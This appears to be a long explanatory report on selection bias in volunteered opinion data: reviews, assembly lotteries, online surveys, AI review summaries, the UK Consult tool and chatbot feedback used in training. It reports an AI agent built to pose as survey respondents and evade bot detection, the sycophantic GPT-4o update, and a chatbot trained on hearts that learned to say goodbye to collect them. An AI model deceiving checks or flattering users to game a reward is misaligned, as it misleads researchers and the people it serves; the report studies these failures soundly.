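Choi and colleagues estimate that each additional review reduced a product's return rate by 8.1% on average, and by up to 11.9% when the product had few reviews or none. Fewer returns suggest that buyers had a better idea of what they were getting. But texts worked worst for products with no reviews, where they raised the chance of a review by an estimated 0.4%, compared with 1.7% where they worked best. Finding another way to get a first review for those products would therefore help more than sending more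 texts.

### Drawing a panel from volunteers

A citizens' assembly is a group of residents who study a question together and recommend a policy. The organisers usually choose its members by lottery (*sortition*). They send invitations to randomly chosen people or households, and those who accept form a pool. The organisers then draw the members from this pool in a second lottery. Although the invitations are random, the pool is made up of volunteers.

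Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues developed a method for the second lottery in *Fair Algorithms for Selecting Citizens' Assemblies* (2021). The organisers first set quotas, such as between 19 and 21 women on a panel of 40. The lottery then chooses among whole panels that satisfy every quota.

Ideally, every volunteer would have the same chance of selection. Quotas often make this impossible, because groups with few volunteers have to fill more seats per volunteer. Flanigan and colleagues use a rule called LEXIMIN to make the chances as fair as the quotas allow. It sets the probability of choosing each possible panel so that the smallest individual chance of selection is as large as possible. It then does the same for the next smallest chance without reducing the first, and so on.

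Suppose seven people volunteer for a two-seat panel that must have one woman and one man, and one homeowner and one renter. Of the seven valid panels, six pair a woman who owns her home with a man who rents, and one pairs the only woman who rents with the only man who owns.

| Volunteers | Number | Chance each, if all valid panels are equally likely | Chance each, under LEXIMIN |
|---|---|---|---|
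| Women who own | 3 | 29% | 25% |
| Men who rent | 2 | 43% | 37.5% |
| Woman who rents | 1 | 14% | 25% |
| Man who owns | 1 | 14% | 25% |

Let *q* be the probability of choosing the woman who rents and the man who owns. The three women who own share the remaining probability, 1 − *q*. The smallest chance anyone has is largest when *q* = (1 − *q*)/3, which makes *q* 25%. The two men who rent share the other 75%. One could have a 50% chance and the other 25% without anyone falling below 25%, but LEXIMIN gives them 37.5% each because that raises the lower of their two chances.

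A real pool has too many possible panels to list, so the algorithm searches for the ones it needs. Flanigan and colleagues used data from ten assemblies to compare it with an earlier method that filled seats one at a time. The earlier method gave some volunteers almost no chance of selection, while LEXIMIN made the chances much more equal. By the time the paper came out, organisers had used the algorithm for more than 40 assemblies.

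### What quotas repair and what they leave

Suppose a town wants a panel of 20 to consider closing a street to cars. It invites 1,000 younger and 1,000 older residents. Among those invited, 60% of the younger residents and 40% of the older ones favour the closure, so support is 50% overall. Older residents are three times as likely as younger ones to accept. In the table's second row, supporters in each age group are also twice as likely as opponents to accept.

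| Who accepts | Younger volunteers in favour | Older volunteers in favour | Support in the pool | Expected support on a panel with ten from each age group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depends only on age | 12 of 20 | 24 of 60 | 45% | 50% |
| Depends on age and opinion | 12 of 16 | 24 of 42 | 62% | 66% |

In the first case, the age quota corrects the bias. In the second, it makes the panel less representative of opinion, because the shortage of younger residents had partly offset the surplus of supporters. LEXIMIN cannot correct this, because it equalises chances only among people in the pool, which excludes anyone who ignored the invitation.

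The organisers could also ask volunteers for their opinion when they sign up and set a quota for each view. Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020, had a quota for how concerned its members were about climate change. Setting such a quota requires a trustworthy estimate of opinion in the whole population, which might come from a random survey. Even with such a quota, opponents who volunteer may differ from opponents who threw the invitation letter away, for example by being more willing to change their minds.

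Quotas balance a panel's membership before it meets, whereas weights could only adjust the results afterwards. Counting one younger member as three, as a pollster might, wouldn't bring three people's knowledge to the discussion.

### Paid respondents who give false answers

Airbnb could limit its coupons to people who had stayed at a listing. Companies that run opt-in survey panels often know much less about the people they pay, and those people can earn the reward without reading the questions. Payment may therefore bring in more responses but make them less truthful.

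The bogus respondents in Pew's opt-in samples, who said "yes" to implausibly many questions, distort estimates of rare things the most. If 1% of people receive workers' compensation and 5% of respondents say yes to everything, the estimate will be about 6%. For something true of half the population, the same respondents would raise the estimate only from 50% to 52.5%.

Trap questions caught many of these people, but they may not catch an AI system that reads every question carefully. 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys* describes a 2025 study in which Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI agent that answered surveys as an invented person with consistent traits. The agent evaded detection 99.8% of the time and avoided giving itself away on tasks that are easy for a language model but almost impossible for a human.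 Most of the tests used OpenAI's o4-mini, and much more capable models are now available.

Westwood also found that adding between 10 and 52 fake responses to each of seven major national polls from before the 2024 US presidential election would have changed which candidate was ahead. So few would have been enough partly because the race was close. In a poll of 1,500 people where one candidate leads by 15 respondents, adding 16 fake responses reverses the lead. Moving a tied poll of that size to 60% for one candidate would take 375.

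Even 375 AI responses would cost less than $20, at about five cents each. People typically earn $1.50 for completing a survey, so somebody with no interest in the result could still make money from fake responses. Westwood measured what an AI agent could do, so these figures do not show how many commercial survey responses already come from AI.

### Countermeasures and their costs

Westwood suggests being more open about how surveys recruit people and checking respondents' identities more thoroughly, though such checks raise privacy concerns. Researchers could also recruit from lists of addresses or registered voters, so that people cannot sign themselves up.

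Verasight's *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research”* (2025) describes how the survey company tries to keep AI agents out of its surveys. Verasight requires a US mobile number from a paid carrier, checks respondents' locations and compares their details with public records. It also looks for contradictions between a person's answers to different surveys, and limits how many surveys each person can take. The company considers it extremely unlikely that an AI agent could pass all these checks, but it sells access to its own panel and gives no test results to support the claim.

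Limiting the number of surveys reduces the profit from faking responses, but it would do less to deter someone who wants to influence a particular poll. Checking public records can also exclude honest respondents, as Mercer's voter-file matching did with those who had withheld their contact details.

Sterner describes the same trade-off for online reviews, where strict verification can reduce fakes but worsen selection bias. If people who distrust institutions are less willing to prove who they are, stricter identity checks could make a survey about trust less accurate.

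Recruiting people by post at randomly chosen addresses makes it much harder for one operator to enter a panel hundreds of times. It is less effective against a genuine panel member who lets an AI system fill in the survey and keeps the payment.

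## What language models do to the opinions they summarise

The 59 reviews of the first hotel already overstate how many guests were unhappy. Summarising them with a language model adds a second round of selection. The software may show the model only some of the reviews, and the model may leave out some of their points or replace counts with words such as "most" or "some".

Suppose the model reads ten of the reviews, nine satisfied and one unhappy, and writes that guests enjoyed their stay but some complained about noise. A reader can't tell whether "some" means one person in ten or one in three. Here the second selection happens to cancel the first, because 10% of all guests were unhappy, the same share as in the ten reviews. At a hotel where delighted guests wrote most of the reviews, leaving out complaints would make the summary even less accurate.

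### Choosing which reviews the model reads

Many AI tools answer questions about a large collection of texts using *retrieval-augmented generation*. Software turns the question and each text into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then ranks the texts by how close their numbers are to the question's. A language model writes an answer from the top few texts. The ranking does not ensure that these texts have the same mix of opinions as the whole collection.

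In *WARP*, Thakur, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) argue that the ranking tends to favour the largest group of similar reviews. In their example, 60% of a hotel's reviewers are satisfied and 40% complain about noise, but the search returns mostly reviews from the satisfied group. The answer therefore doesn't show how common the complaints are, even though every claim in it comes from a real review.

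WARP, a method developed at Amazon, selects documents whose mix of opinions matches a target. A language model first rates each document's opinion of a topic on a scale from −30 (strongly negative) to +30 (strongly positive) in steps of ten, with neutral and mixed opinions at 0. The target is the share of documents at each of the seven points.

WARP then measures how far a selection is from the target with the *Wasserstein distance*, which reflects both how many opinions are in the wrong place and how far they would have to move. On this scale it is

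distance = 10 × Σ |*P*(*s*) − *Q*(*s*)|,

where *P*(*s*) is the share of the target at or below point *s*, and *Q*(*s*) is the same share for the selection. Suppose 40% of a hotel's reviews are at −20 and 60% at +20, but a search returns one review at −20 and nine at +20. *P* and *Q* differ by 0.3 at four points (−20, −10, 0 and +10), so the distance is 12. Equivalently, 30% of the selected reviews would have to move 40 points.

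The distance is smaller for a near miss than for a reversal. If the search returned six reviews at +20 and four mild complaints at −10, the distance would be 4. If those four were instead raves at +30, it would be 20. A measure that ignored the order of the points would score both selections the same, because each has four reviews in the wrong category.

The simplest version of WARP starts with an empty selection and repeatedly adds whichever document on the topic leaves the smallest distance to the target. If two documents tie, it takes the one that ranked higher in the search. For the same hotel, with reviews only at −20 and +20, the first pick is positive (distance 16), the second negative (4), the third positive (2.7), the fourth negative (4) and the fifth positive (0). The selection then has three positive reviews and two negative ones, which matches the target exactly. If the search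 has returned too few documents expressing a particular opinion, WARP can run another search for more of them before it starts selecting.

Thakur and colleagues tested several versions with 156 questions about 26 topics, such as hotel breakfasts and the resale value of cars. Each method selected 20 documents from 200 candidates. The table shows the version they recommend for each collection, without the extra search.

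| Collection | Documents | Distance with ordinary search | Distance with WARP | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon seller forums | 8,000 | 10.3 | 5.9 | 43% |
| Yelp hotel reviews | 14,000 | 13.6 | 2.8 | 80% |
| Car reviews | 13,000 | 13.3 | 4.1 | 69% |

Much of the improvement on Yelp came from discarding irrelevant reviews. Only 40% of the reviews that the ordinary search selected discussed the topic, and removing the rest reduced the distance by 46% before WARP did any balancing. Using the Wasserstein distance mattered less. When the researchers replaced it with a measure that ignores the order of the points, the distance on Yelp rose only from 2.8 to 3.0.

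The seller forums had too few posts on each topic, so the version used there also accepted posts about other topics. Only 45% of the posts it selected were on topic, so it matched the mix of opinions partly by including off-topic ones.

Thakur and colleagues used the same AI labels to set the target and measure the error, which could have made the method look better than it was. They therefore checked the Yelp results against reviewers' own star ratings, which WARP had not used. By this measure, the distance still fell by at least 47%.

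By default, WARP's target is the distribution of opinions in the collected documents. Thakur and colleagues do not claim that this distribution matches the population's, and they warn that matching a biased sample closely can give a summary "false authority". For the first hotel, the target would be 34% unhappy reviews, although only 10% of the guests were unhappy. An operator with trustworthy outside figures could use them as the target instead.

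### Proportionality and coverage

A summary can show each view at its true frequency (*proportionality*) or mention every distinct view at least once (*coverage*). These aims conflict when space is short. If 5% of reviewers found a hotel unsafe and the model summarises five reviews, proportionality would require a quarter of a review expressing that view. The sample must either omit a serious complaint or include one such review, which makes the complaint 20% of the evidence.

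Thakur and colleagues had five language models compare answers, each written from five documents. Answers based on WARP's simplest version beat those based on ordinary search in 51 cases, lost in 8 and tied in 97. That version won 86% of the cases that weren't ties, but only about a third of all cases.

They also tested a method that picks opinions as different from one another as possible. WARP did better than this method by 8 percentage points when the judges looked at whether answers reflected how common each view was, but the two did about equally well when the judges looked only at whether answers mentioned every view. A written summary can partly avoid the conflict between covering every view and showing how common each one is by giving numbers, such as 3 of 59 reviewers feeling unsafe.

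The fairness standard in *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi, 2025) is that a summary should be equally likely to cover the content of any document, whatever its sentiment or political leaning, so a group of documents should get space in proportion to its size. Li and colleagues measured the imbalance in individual summaries of product reviews and tweets, and the average lean across many such summaries.

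For three small language models, the imbalance in individual summaries averaged about 5.1 on a scale where 0 is perfectly fair, while the lean across all summaries was only 1.3 to 1.6. Most of the imbalances therefore cancelled out across summaries, but that is little help to a shopper who reads the summary of only one product.

Li and colleagues then had each model write one summary from all the documents and two more after removing some documents from one group or another. They trained each model to prefer the fairest of its three summaries over the least fair. This training reduced the overall lean by 62% to 73%, but it reduced the imbalance in individual summaries by only 12% to 21%.

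### Minority views in summaries of public opinion

The largest human test of AI summaries of public opinion is DeliberationBank, a dataset introduced in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025). It contains written opinions from 3,000 Americans, 300 on each of ten questions about technology, social media and public policy. Five language models wrote 750 summaries of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion, then rated a summary on how well it represented that opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and whether it was suitable for policymakers.

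When the researchers gave language models the same rating task, the models' ratings never correlated with the human ones above 0.4. They then trained a much smaller model on the human ratings, and it reached about 0.48. Each person rated from the standpoint of their own opinion, and nobody else rated the same item from that standpoint. The study therefore can't show how closely two people would have agreed, or how much of the shortfall was due to the models.

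The researchers used this smaller model to score summaries by 18 language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Overall scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.62 out of 1. Summaries improved as the number of opinions rose from 10 to about 100, but not much after that.

To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI had changed people's lives. They asked each participant, "Do you think your opinion differs from that of most Americans?" Summaries represented the people who answered "yes" less well than everyone else, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. The tariff gap was as large as the difference in overall score between the best and worst of the 18 models.

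The researchers also used software to find opinions that were unusual in content, and these scored 0.03 to 0.04 lower on average. When they divided the opinions at random instead, the gap almost disappeared.

Lower scores for unusual opinions are not necessarily a fault, because a proportional summary of 1,000 opinions would have little room for something like one participant's use of AI to help brew kombucha. But of the opinions that were either unusual or came from people who thought they were in a minority, fewer than 10% were both. Many people who thought they were in a minority had expressed fairly common views, such as uncertainty about the effects of tariffs, so rarity can't fully explain why the summaries represented them less well. The researchers suggest that these people wrote with less confidence, which made their opinions easier to overlook.

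All these gaps depend on the trained model's scores, which match human ratings only moderately well. There is evidence under both definitions that summaries underrepresent minority views, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Counting opinions before writing

One remedy is to combine the opinions first and use the language model only to describe the result. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) tests this on film reviews. A language model reads each review and records whether the critic liked each of seven aspects, including the plot, script and performances. A formula then finds the overall description that disagrees least with the critics. A language model turns each part of that description into a sentence, then combines the sentences into a paragraph.

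The result depends on how the formula combines disagreements. Suppose two critics like both the plot and the acting, and a third dislikes both. Minimising the total number of disagreements gives "good plot, good acting", which leaves out the third critic's view. Minimising the largest disagreement with any one critic gives a tie between "good plot, bad acting" and "bad plot, good acting", because each differs from every critic's view on one point. Aghaebe and colleagues average tied descriptions, so the summary would call both aspects mixed. This shows that the critics disagreed but hides that two of the three liked both.

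They compared this approach with asking a language model to merge all the reviews itself. Another language model, GPT-4.1, scored the summaries out of 10.

| Model writing the summary | Showing disagreement: model merges | Showing disagreement: formula merges | Showing how common views are: model merges | Showing how common views are: formula merges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 3 billion parameters | 1.2 | 6.4 | 1.3 | 6.6 |
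| LLaMA, 8 billion | 3.3 | 6.8 | 3.5 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.9 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 6.4 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| GPT-5 | 6.7 | 5.1 | 6.8 | 6.2 |

The formula greatly improved the summaries from the two LLaMA models, made little difference to the Qwen ones and made GPT-5's worse. It may therefore do little to improve summaries from today's strongest models. But it lets someone check the combined opinions before the model writes anything.

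The evidence covers only film critics, who write clearly and tend to discuss the same aspects. It also comes mostly from an AI judge, although the researchers read summaries for 50 films themselves and saw similar patterns.

### Whether shopping summaries are too positive

*Soft Deception by Design* (Quan and Shen, 2026) compared the AI summaries of 905 American hotels on Tripadvisor with 96,630 customer reviews. It measured sentiment with VADER, a program that scores text from −1 to +1 according to its positive and negative words. The summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71. The gap was larger for hotels with low ratings or few reviews.

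Quan and Shen conclude that the summaries soften criticism, but VADER's scale could produce much of the gap by itself. The program adds up a text's word scores to get a total *x*, then converts it to *x*/√(*x*² + 15), so all strongly positive texts score close to 1. Suppose eight of a hotel's ten reviews each total 12 and the other two each total −1. The eight score 0.95 and the two score −0.25, so the average across all ten is 0.71. A summary with the same mix of words would total 9.4 and score 0.92.

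A proportional summary could therefore look much more positive than the reviews. The difference would tend to be larger for hotels with mixed reviews, which could help explain the result for low-rated hotels. Counting how often summaries mention a common complaint would be a better test.

Other summaries have leaned the opposite way. Amazon introduced AI review summaries in August 2023, and a few months later Bloomberg's *Amazon sellers say misleading AI product reviews threaten sales* (2023) reported that some of them exaggerated negative feedback. Bloomberg looked at only a few dozen summaries, and Amazon may have changed its system since.

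### Fake reviews and common themes

Amazon's system first identifies the themes that reviews mention most often. It then determines whether the reviews that mention each theme are positive or negative, and a small language model writes the summary. Reviews that mention none of the themes do not affect this classification.

AI summaries may give fake reviews extra influence, according to a preliminary draft, *AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews* (Zhai and Ching, 2026). People who write fake reviews often know little about the product, so they praise general features that other reviewers also mention. A genuine customer is more likely to describe a particular detail, such as how a lamp fits on a narrow shelf.

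Zhai and Ching compared reviews that earlier research had classified as fake or authentic. They found that fake reviews mentioned an average of 0.40 of Amazon's themes, compared with 0.21 for authentic ones. Fake reviews were also 25% longer, but that is too little to explain nearly twice as many themes. If 18% of a product's reviews are fake, roughly the average in their data, those reviews would supply about 29% of the mentions.

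Zhai and Ching then collected data on 16,851 Amazon products and identified suspicious products using grades from RateBud, a website that rates the credibility of reviews. Summaries for suspicious products were about a tenth of a star more positive than those for other products with similar ratings. RateBud's grades depend partly on the text of the reviews, so they may favour products whose reviews are less repetitive. But the researchers found a similar pattern when they compared products sold by other companies with those sold by Amazon itself, which rarely buys fake reviews.

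The difference between Amazon's own products and others disappeared among products over about $100. Sellers usually refund the people who write fake reviews for them, so fake reviews of expensive products cost more and are probably rarer. The disappearance therefore supports the explanation that fake reviews caused the difference.

After Amazon introduced the summaries, the sales ranks of suspicious products improved by about 20% relative to other products. The evidence that the summaries caused this is weaker, because Amazon did not randomly choose which products got them, and another change around the same time could have helped the same sellers.

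### The effect of summaries on later reviews

Summaries can also affect who writes reviews. *The Effect of Review Summary* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared reviews of the same hotels on Tripadvisor and Expedia before and after Tripadvisor introduced AI summaries. After the change, Tripadvisor received fewer and shorter reviews, with higher ratings.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that some people no longer write a review when a summary already makes their point. This mainly reduced the number of strongly negative reviews, especially for lower-status hotels. They also found signs that inexperienced reviewers imitated the summaries.

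If a quarter of the first hotel's 20 unhappy reviewers stayed silent for this reason, the unhappy share of reviews would fall from 34% to 28%, even though the guests' opinions had not changed. This would make the reviews slightly more representative, because unhappy guests were overrepresented, but it would make them less representative at a hotel where unhappy guests were already underrepresented. In both cases, the next summary would draw on reviews that the previous one had influenced.

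### How the UK government's Consult tool works

Governments face a similar task when they ask the public to comment on a policy. The UK government runs about 600 consultations a year, some of which get more than 100,000 responses. Civil servants or contractors traditionally read the responses, agree on a list of themes and record which themes each response mentions.

Consult, a tool built by a government team called the Incubator for AI, does much of this with a language model. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) describes the steps. The model first decides whether each response agrees or disagrees with the proposal. It lists themes for one batch of responses at a time, merges similar themes and rewords them neutrally. Officials can add, edit or remove themes, and the model then assigns each response to every theme that applies. A dashboard shows how often each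 theme came up and lets officials read the original responses.

To compare two sets of themes for the same response, the team uses the *F1 score*:

F1 = 2 × themes in both sets / (themes in first set + themes in second set).

If Consult assigns themes A and B and a reviewer chooses A, B and C, the score is 2 × 2 / (2 + 3), or 0.8. A score of 1 means the two sets of themes are identical. The scores in the table are averages across responses.

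| Consultation | Consult and reviewers | Reviewers and each other |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures, Scotland | 0.76 | – |
| Water industry | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Disability benefits | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Disability benefits, campaign responses, first test | 0.46 and 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Disability benefits, campaign responses, second test | 0.86 | – |

The Scottish result comes from French, Ryall and colleagues (2026), in *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report*, and the water result comes from the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses about the water industry in about two hours for £240, and experts spent another 22 hours checking them.

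Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers the consultation on disability benefits, for which 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses. The team concluded that Consult matched the reviewers more closely than they matched each other. However, the reviewers saw Consult's themes first and changed them only if they disagreed, so this result would be likely even if Consult made many mistakes.

Suppose two reviewers each independently change Consult's themes for 27% of responses. Each would agree with Consult on 73% of responses, but both would leave the themes unchanged for only 53%. Unless they often made identical changes, they would agree with each other less than with Consult. A reviewer who approved everything without reading it would give Consult a perfect score.

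An earlier test compared the themes that Consult and two policy advisers identified in a sample of responses with those identified by a senior adviser. DSIT reports that Consult matched the senior adviser on 62% of themes, while the two policy advisers matched on 70% to 73%. This test was stricter because it required an exact match, but it used only 200 responses to each of three questions and an older model, GPT-4o.

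Consult's mistakes had little effect on which themes ranked highest. On the disability consultation, reviewers' changes moved a theme by half a place in the ranking on average, and no theme moved more than three places. That check left out themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of responses, so it is weak evidence about rare concerns. Reviewers added almost three times as many themes as they removed, which suggests that Consult tends to miss themes more often than it wrongly adds them.

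The Incubator for AI is testing Consult on a few live consultations and plans to make it more widely available in 2027, according to its *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*.

### People who did not respond to the consultation

The F1 score measures how well Consult sorts the responses it receives. Suppose opponents of a street closure make up 20% of a town's residents but 80% of respondents. If Consult sorted every response correctly, it would still report 80% opposition. Misreading 5% of the responses would change that figure by at most 5 percentage points, whereas self-selection added 60.

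Organised campaigns can also change who responds. The Independent Water Commission's *Interim summary of responses* included answers to two campaign surveys, one run by the group Organise and the other by 38 Degrees with Surfers Against Sewage. The respondents may have valuable knowledge of polluted water, but the number of responses partly reflects how many supporters each campaign could reach.

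A bias check in the disability consultation found that Consult was about equally accurate for respondents with and without a disability. But the check covered only people who responded. If some disabled people were too ill to respond, their concerns would be missing from the responses that both Consult and the reviewers read.

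## Feedback that chatbot users volunteer: ratings, clicks and leaderboard votes

Chatbot users can usually rate every reply they get, but they rarely do. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites feedback rates of 0.5% to 5% for chatbots in public use, with some topics getting 10 to 30 times as much feedback as others. Users of Meta's AI chatbot can press and hold a message to give it a heart, and *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of messages get one. Companies use this feedback to choose between versions of a model and sometimes as a reward in training, so a few people's clicks can affect the replies that everyone else gets.

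### The selections behind one thumbs-up

A developer receives a thumbs-up only if someone uses the chatbot, asks it for a particular kind of help, reaches a point in the conversation where reacting feels natural, and bothers to click. People who avoid chatbots have no influence. Among users, those with strong opinions may click the most, as with hotel reviews. *From customer survey feedback to software improvements* (2025) gives this as its example of bias in a feedback button but offers no measurements.

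Feedback also varies with the task. Han and colleagues found that hearts clustered in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 replies and users like 80% of them, whatever the task. Suppose also that people who want help with code click thumbs-up on 0.5% of the replies they like, while people who want company do so on 5%. Both groups click thumbs-down on 2% of the replies they dislike.

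| Use | Replies | Satisfied | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Positive share of clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with code | 8,000 | 80% | 32 | 32 | 50% |
| Company | 2,000 | 80% | 80 | 8 | 91% |
| Total | 10,000 | 80% | 112 | 40 | 74% |

Conversations people have for company account for 20% of the replies but 71% of the thumbs-ups. A reward model fitted to these clicks could predict them fairly well just by recognising these conversations, without learning anything about which replies are good.

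Weighting each task by its share of replies would give 58% positive, further from the true 80% than the raw 74%, because within each task, whether users click still depends on whether they liked the reply.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

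OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's early assessment is that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company thinks the clicks probably amplified the problem, because user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

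A small change in weights can reverse which answer wins. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.8, while the click signal gives them 0.2 and 0.9. If clicks make up 10% of the total reward, the frank answer wins by 0.92 to 0.81, but if they make up 30%, the flattering answer wins by 0.83 to 0.76.

Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's pre-deployment checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and it released the update because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision.

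The incident is weak evidence about self-selection, though people often cite it as a failure of thumbs-up data. People who click may enjoy flattery more than those who don't, but if most people enjoy it, ratings from a random sample of users would have rewarded it too. OpenAI does not compare the tastes of the two groups in either of its statements. The trial did include usage patterns, which also cover users who never click, so its positive results are slight evidence that the appeal was fairly broad, but OpenAI gives no figures.

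Better sampling would fix only part of the problem. Suppose 75% of people who click prefer the flattering answer to the frank one, compared with 60% of all users. The reward-model formula given earlier would put the flattering answer 1.10 points ahead based on the clicks. A random sample of all users would reduce that lead to 0.41 points, but training would still push the model towards flattery.

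Timing is also a problem. OpenAI said in its first statement that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Someone who enjoys being told that a business plan is brilliant may think differently after losing money on it. Immediate ratings from a random sample of users would have the same fault. Asking those users again a month later might help.

### Thumbs-ups at the end of a conversation

Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) at Meta found more direct evidence of selection by looking at when users click. *CharacterFlywheel* describes how they trained the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They fitted models to predict users' reactions, including the chance that a reply would get a thumbs-up, and found several biases.

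Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the model that predicted thumbs-ups learned to score flattery highly. Users also tended to skip the button when the chatbot asked a clarifying question and click it once they had a concrete answer, so the model scored long answers above useful questions. The ratio of positive to negative reactions varied widely between tasks such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the model could score replies by recognising the task, as in the invented example above. It also gave too much weight to the mood of earlier messages. The paper describes these patterns mostly without numbers, so it is hard to tell which distorted the model's scores most.

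A developer can correct for some tasks getting more clicks than others by comparing replies to the same request. The moment in the conversation is harder to correct for because, unlike a poll respondent's age, it can change in response to how the data is used. A chatbot trained on clicks can learn to say goodbye, which brings users to the point where they are most likely to click.

Nie and colleagues therefore decided not to train their characters directly on predicted clicks. Another reason was that real users engaged less with their twelfth version than with the previous one, even though it beat that version more than 70% of the time according to a reward model. The researchers attribute this to overfitting the reward model. Their main reward came from trained annotators who compared replies. They used the predicted chances that a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation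 only to help rank candidate replies when choosing training examples.

### Training a chatbot to get more hearts

Han and colleagues trained directly on a predicted reaction in an experiment with Meta's AI chatbot. They collected a million replies, 100,000 of which had received a heart, and fitted a model to predict which ones had. They oversampled replies with hearts because a million typical replies would have included only about 1,000 of them.

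Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with how often users gave hearts. The researchers then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight they gave to predicted hearts. They kept the weights for helpfulness and safety fixed at 0.7 and 0.3. They assigned users to the versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

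| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness scores come from a reward model fitted to annotators' judgments, so they do not measure what users thought. The other columns come from live conversations. The chatbot became more cheerful, and both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one conversation, the version with the largest weight repeatedly said goodbye in response to a series of meaningless messages. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get a heart.

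The 28% increase means that about 128 replies in every 100,000 got a heart, up from 100. The experiment does not show whether people liked the rest more or less than before. Some of the extra hearts may reflect real enjoyment, since the largest increases came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where people may want a warmer tone.

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them were more likely to come back. People who gave hearts to a 10-percentage-point higher share of their first-day replies had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. But people who already like a chatbot are likely to give hearts and return, so the correlation does not show that getting more hearts would keep anyone else.

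The model that predicted hearts also gave lower scores to justified refusals, because users rarely give a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to counteract this.

### Why no click does not mean dislike

Han and colleagues labelled every reply without a heart as a negative example, although most users who like a reply never react to it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, try to avoid this mistake with ImplicitRM, a method that learns from things users do anyway, such as copying a reply.

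The method assumes that people copy a reply only if they like it and are in a situation where they would act on liking it. A student collecting facts for an essay might copy half of the good answers, while someone chatting about their day would copy almost none. These two conditions divide interactions into four groups, and replies are copied only in the group where both hold. The groups are *latent*, meaning that nobody can tell directly which of the other three an uncopied reply belongs to.

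Let *p* be the chance that the user likes a reply and *t* the chance that they would act. Leaving out a small constant that the researchers add to the calculation, the chance that an uncopied reply belongs to a user who liked it is

*p*(1 − *t*) / (1 − *pt*).

The numerator is the chance that a user likes the reply but doesn't copy it, and the denominator is the chance that a user doesn't copy it. The table gives the chance that a user liked an uncopied reply when *p* is 80%, with *t* at 50% for factual answers and 5% for casual chat.

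| Group | Liked it | Would act | Copied it | Uncopied factual answer | Uncopied chat reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0% | 0% |
| Negative and active | No | Yes | No | 17% | 1% |
| Positive and passive | Yes | No | No | 67% | 79% |
| Negative and passive | No | No | No | 17% | 20% |

Users who give no feedback are more likely to have disliked a factual answer (33%) than a casual chat reply (21%), but in both cases they probably liked it.

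ImplicitRM trains one model to estimate *p* and another to estimate *t* from the text of the prompt and reply. It calculates the chances of the four groups from the current estimates, adjusts both models to fit those chances better, and repeats. If *w* is the chance that the user liked a reply, the model of preferences minimises the average of

−[*w* log *p* + (1 − *w*) log(1 − *p*)].

*w* is 1 for a copied reply and 0.67 for the uncopied factual answer above, which therefore counts as two-thirds liked and one-third disliked. ImplicitRM holds *w* fixed during each adjustment.

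The researchers prove that this objective is unbiased if the estimated group chances are correct. That condition is hard to meet, because the record of copying shows only the product of *p* and *t*. If users copy 10% of the replies to some kind of request, they may like 20% of them and copy half of those, or like 50% and copy a fifth of those. Both explanations fit the record equally well, so which one the method produces depends on details such as the form of the two models and where their estimates start. Choosing correctly requires outside information, for example from asking a random sample of users whether they liked the reply.

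Wang and colleagues tested the method on three datasets in which every reply had a rating. They hid most of the ratings by simulating which users would click, then compared how well the method recovered them with how well others did, including inverse-probability weighting and several techniques designed for data without negative examples. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the true ratings that each method's predictions explain.

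| Dataset | No click counted as dislike | Best of the other methods | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
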